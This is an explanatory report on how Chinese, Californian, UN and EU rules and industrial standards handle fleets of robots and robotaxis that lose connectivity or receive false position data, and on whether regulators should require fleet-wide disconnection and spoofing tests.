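Most binding rules treat a robot or vehicle as a single product. They increasingly require it to stay safe when its connection fails, and some require its maker to report and patch security flaws. A few rules for robotaxis deal with many cars at once. But none of the main rules expressly requires anyone to test a fleet by cutting its network or adding a robot that sends false data.

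### China after Wuhan

A few weeks after the stoppage in Wuhan, China suspended new permits for self-driving vehicles. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to other cities. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the authorities were granting permits again by 23 July 2026.

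A suspension limits how many cars can fail together, while a new mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, is meant to change what a car does when it loses its connection. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the draft was open for public comment from 17 to 24 June. 凤凰网 reports that the draft required the car's onboard system to carry out a "reasonable control strategy" by itself if communication was unstable or remote assistance failed.

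China's government issued the final safety standard for automated driving systems on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Both dates come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* confirms the start date. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems, but not automated parking. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, though the wording may differ from the draft.

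"Reasonable" leaves room for interpretation, but the standard also requires a car to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Such a driver would not stop in the fast lane because a phone had lost its signal, which would weaken any argument a manufacturer might make that stopping in the lane is a reasonable strategy. Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety file and confirm the results with tests.

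Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, come closer to regulating a fleet. An operator must send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer per car or, with special approval, one for every three cars. With that approval, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs 334 officers. If each request took three minutes, they could answer about 6,700 an hour, far more than the 2,000 in the earlier blackout example, but they could not help cars that had lost their connection.

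### California's rules for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, announced a major revision of its rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars must certify that it continuously monitors each car and its communication link, using a redundant network. The company must also describe what the car can do if the link fails and how the company will deal with stopped cars. The DMV does not prescribe one response for every car.

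California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies to submit a safety case, a structured argument that their cars are acceptably safe. The safety case must include the average and maximum delay between a car and its remote assistant, and the tests that show the car can cope with such delays. In San Francisco, the longest waits probably came from a shortage of remote assistants, which a test of the radio link alone would not reveal.

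Since 1 July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one caller waited 53 minutes. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. A car without a connection would not receive it. The rules set no deadline for the cars to leave. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its draft after commenters objected that it went beyond state law.

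Companies must also report immobilizations, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines as stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. In most of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco, the car eventually drove on by itself, so a similar event might produce only about 63 reports.

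Each report must state whether several of the company's cars were stuck at the same time and blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. Few other questions in these rules concern cars failing together. Cars stranded farther apart would not count, but the reports also include times and coordinates, so the DMV could still detect a citywide stoppage.

### What happens to a company that breaks the rules?

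Before April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also reduce the size of a fleet or restrict where and when it drives. In November, it banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Such a restriction suits a fleet with shared software because it can stop every car from repeating the same mistake while the company looks for the cause.

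Police can send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, but the notice carries no set penalty, according to the California State Assembly. A law adding fines for obstruction passed on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the fines apply when a robotaxi blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes. The maximum fine is $10,000, and companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

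A 20-minute delay can be fatal but would not lead to this fine. The US had no federal law on the safety of self-driving vehicles as of May 2026, according to Gioino, so requirements differ between states.

### UN rules on hacking and automated driving

UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. The EU, Japan and other countries apply it, but the US does not. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cyber risks before it can get a vehicle type approved. It must also keep watching for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

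The regulation's list of threats includes false messages sent over direct vehicle radio, Sybil attacks, and attacks that shut down the servers a vehicle relies on. To counter false messages, it requires the vehicle to check that the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered. This protects against forged messages but does little against false data from a car with a valid identity.

California's rules have a similar gap. Companies must certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks, including false control commands. A false report of an obstacle can make a car brake just as hard as a false command, but it doesn't count as one.

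The UN also has two newer texts on automated driving, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that a UN working party adopted non-binding guidance on them in September 2026. In November, China, the EU, the US and four other members proposed further work on both texts. The first draft amendments would be due by January 2028 and the last a year later. The amendments could require fleet tests, but probably not before 2028.

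The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which is in force, amended them in March 2026.

### Robots as machines and connected products

Warehouse robots in the EU fall under different laws from cars. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Under the text adopted in 2023, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must record changes to that software.

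Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. If a machine has wireless control, a failed or faulty connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that stops when it loses its signal may meet this requirement in an empty aisle, but may not if it blocks an emergency exit.

The Machinery Regulation concerns the state of a machine when its manufacturer sells it. Security flaws are often found later, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) addresses these. It covers most products that connect to a network, and any cloud service from the manufacturer that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Road vehicles with EU type approval are exempt.

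Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents. They do not have to report flaws that only researchers have demonstrated, like those in Unitree's robots.

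From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Products must have secure default settings, which should make it harder to sell a robot with its message signing switched off. The duty to patch does not cover robots sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies them later, so it may never apply to many robots now in use.

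### What the industrial standards ask

Industrial standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but companies often use them to show that they have met a legal requirement. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, which are essentially programmable arms. Its first part is for the robot's manufacturer, and its second is for the company that installs the robot in a workplace. Both companies must identify hazards and reduce them, for example with reliable emergency stops and speed limits. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety.

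ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, is more relevant to robots that only carry shelves, because they have no arm. It requires these vehicles to detect people in their path and stop in time, which protects workers even if the fleet software sends a robot the wrong way.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial networks. Under these standards, the operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them. For example, the robots might be in one zone and the office computers in another. Each zone gets a target security level from 1, for protection against accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Higher levels require stronger measures, such as stricter identity checks.

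The series also calls for checks on the content of incoming data that affects the controlled process. A simple check would reject a reported robot position outside the building but would accept one in the wrong aisle unless the software compared it with other evidence.

### One false position in a warehouse

Suppose a robot in an EU warehouse broadcasts that it is in aisle 4 when it is really in aisle 5. The fleet software sends other robots into aisle 5, and they block the way to an emergency exit. The false message may come from an outsider who forged it or from the robot itself, because its positioning is faulty. Once all the EU rules apply, they would cover the case as follows:

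| Rule | Forged by an outsider | Sent by the faulty robot | What the rule examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, if people are in danger | Yes, if people are in danger | A machine, or several that work as one |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Only if a security flaw is involved | A product and its maker's cloud service |
| ISO 3691-4 | Only the risk of collision | Only the risk of collision | Mainly the single vehicle |
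| IEC 62443 | Yes | Partly, through checks on data | The network and its parts |
| UN Regulation 155, GB 44721-2026, California's rules | No | No | Road vehicles |

ISO 10218 would apply only if the robots had arms. Each robot could pass its ISO 3691-4 test by stopping in front of a person, but the robots could still block an exit as a group.

The Machinery Regulation could reach further because it also treats a group of machines as one product if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A fleet that takes its routes from one server arguably qualifies. Somebody would then have to assess the risks of the whole fleet, including the risk that a false position affects many robots. If each robot counts as a separate machine, the manufacturer can assess each robot in isolation and leave the remaining risks to the warehouse operator. Decentralized fleets, and fleets that combine robots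 from several manufacturers, are harder to classify.

### Should regulators require fleet tests?

Several of these rules already require tests of security measures, and some require companies to explain how they will respond to an incident. California's safety case must describe how the company tests its response plans, such as through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. A company could therefore test its plan for a network failure through discussion alone, without disconnecting any cars.

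The main argument for fleet tests is that some failures appear only when many robots are involved, such as the queue for remote helpers in San Francisco or the spread of a false claim among robots controlled by language models.

A useful test would be to cut the connection to every robot during normal work, restore it after a few minutes, and check that the robots do not collide or block an exit and that the server copes when they all reconnect at once. In a second test, one robot with a valid identity could report positions that are wrong by an amount the operator does not know in advance. The tester would count how many other robots changed their plans and measure how long the fleet took to exclude the false reports.

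Cost is a serious objection. If 1,000 warehouse robots each make ten deliveries an hour, halting them for a half-hour test means 5,000 fewer deliveries. One test also proves little. If a fleet reacts dangerously to one network failure in ten, ten tests have a 35% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 29 to reduce that chance below 5%. Those 29 tests would mean 145,000 fewer deliveries, and a major software update could make the results outdated. Small operators would also pay much of the same engineering cost for far fewer robots.

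Realistic tests are harder to run on public roads, because disconnecting hundreds of robotaxis in traffic could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Testing empty cars at night would be safer but less realistic, with less traffic and perhaps more empty parking spaces. Simulation can include the traffic, but it may rely on the designers' mistaken assumptions. Companies might also prepare for the specific false data used in the test, when a real attacker would send something else.

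These objections apply more to frequent full-scale tests than to fleet testing in general. An operator could run most tests in simulation, check the results with a few dozen real robots, and disconnect the whole fleet only before a large expansion or a major change to its communications. Regulators could exempt small fleets that cannot endanger the public. Disconnection tests are also easier to justify than tests that insert a robot that sends false data, because whole fleets have already stopped in traffic, while most evidence on robots sending false data comes from laboratories and simulations.

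California might not need a new law to start asking for the results of disconnection tests, because the California DMV can already ask an applicant for any further information it considers necessary to assess safety.
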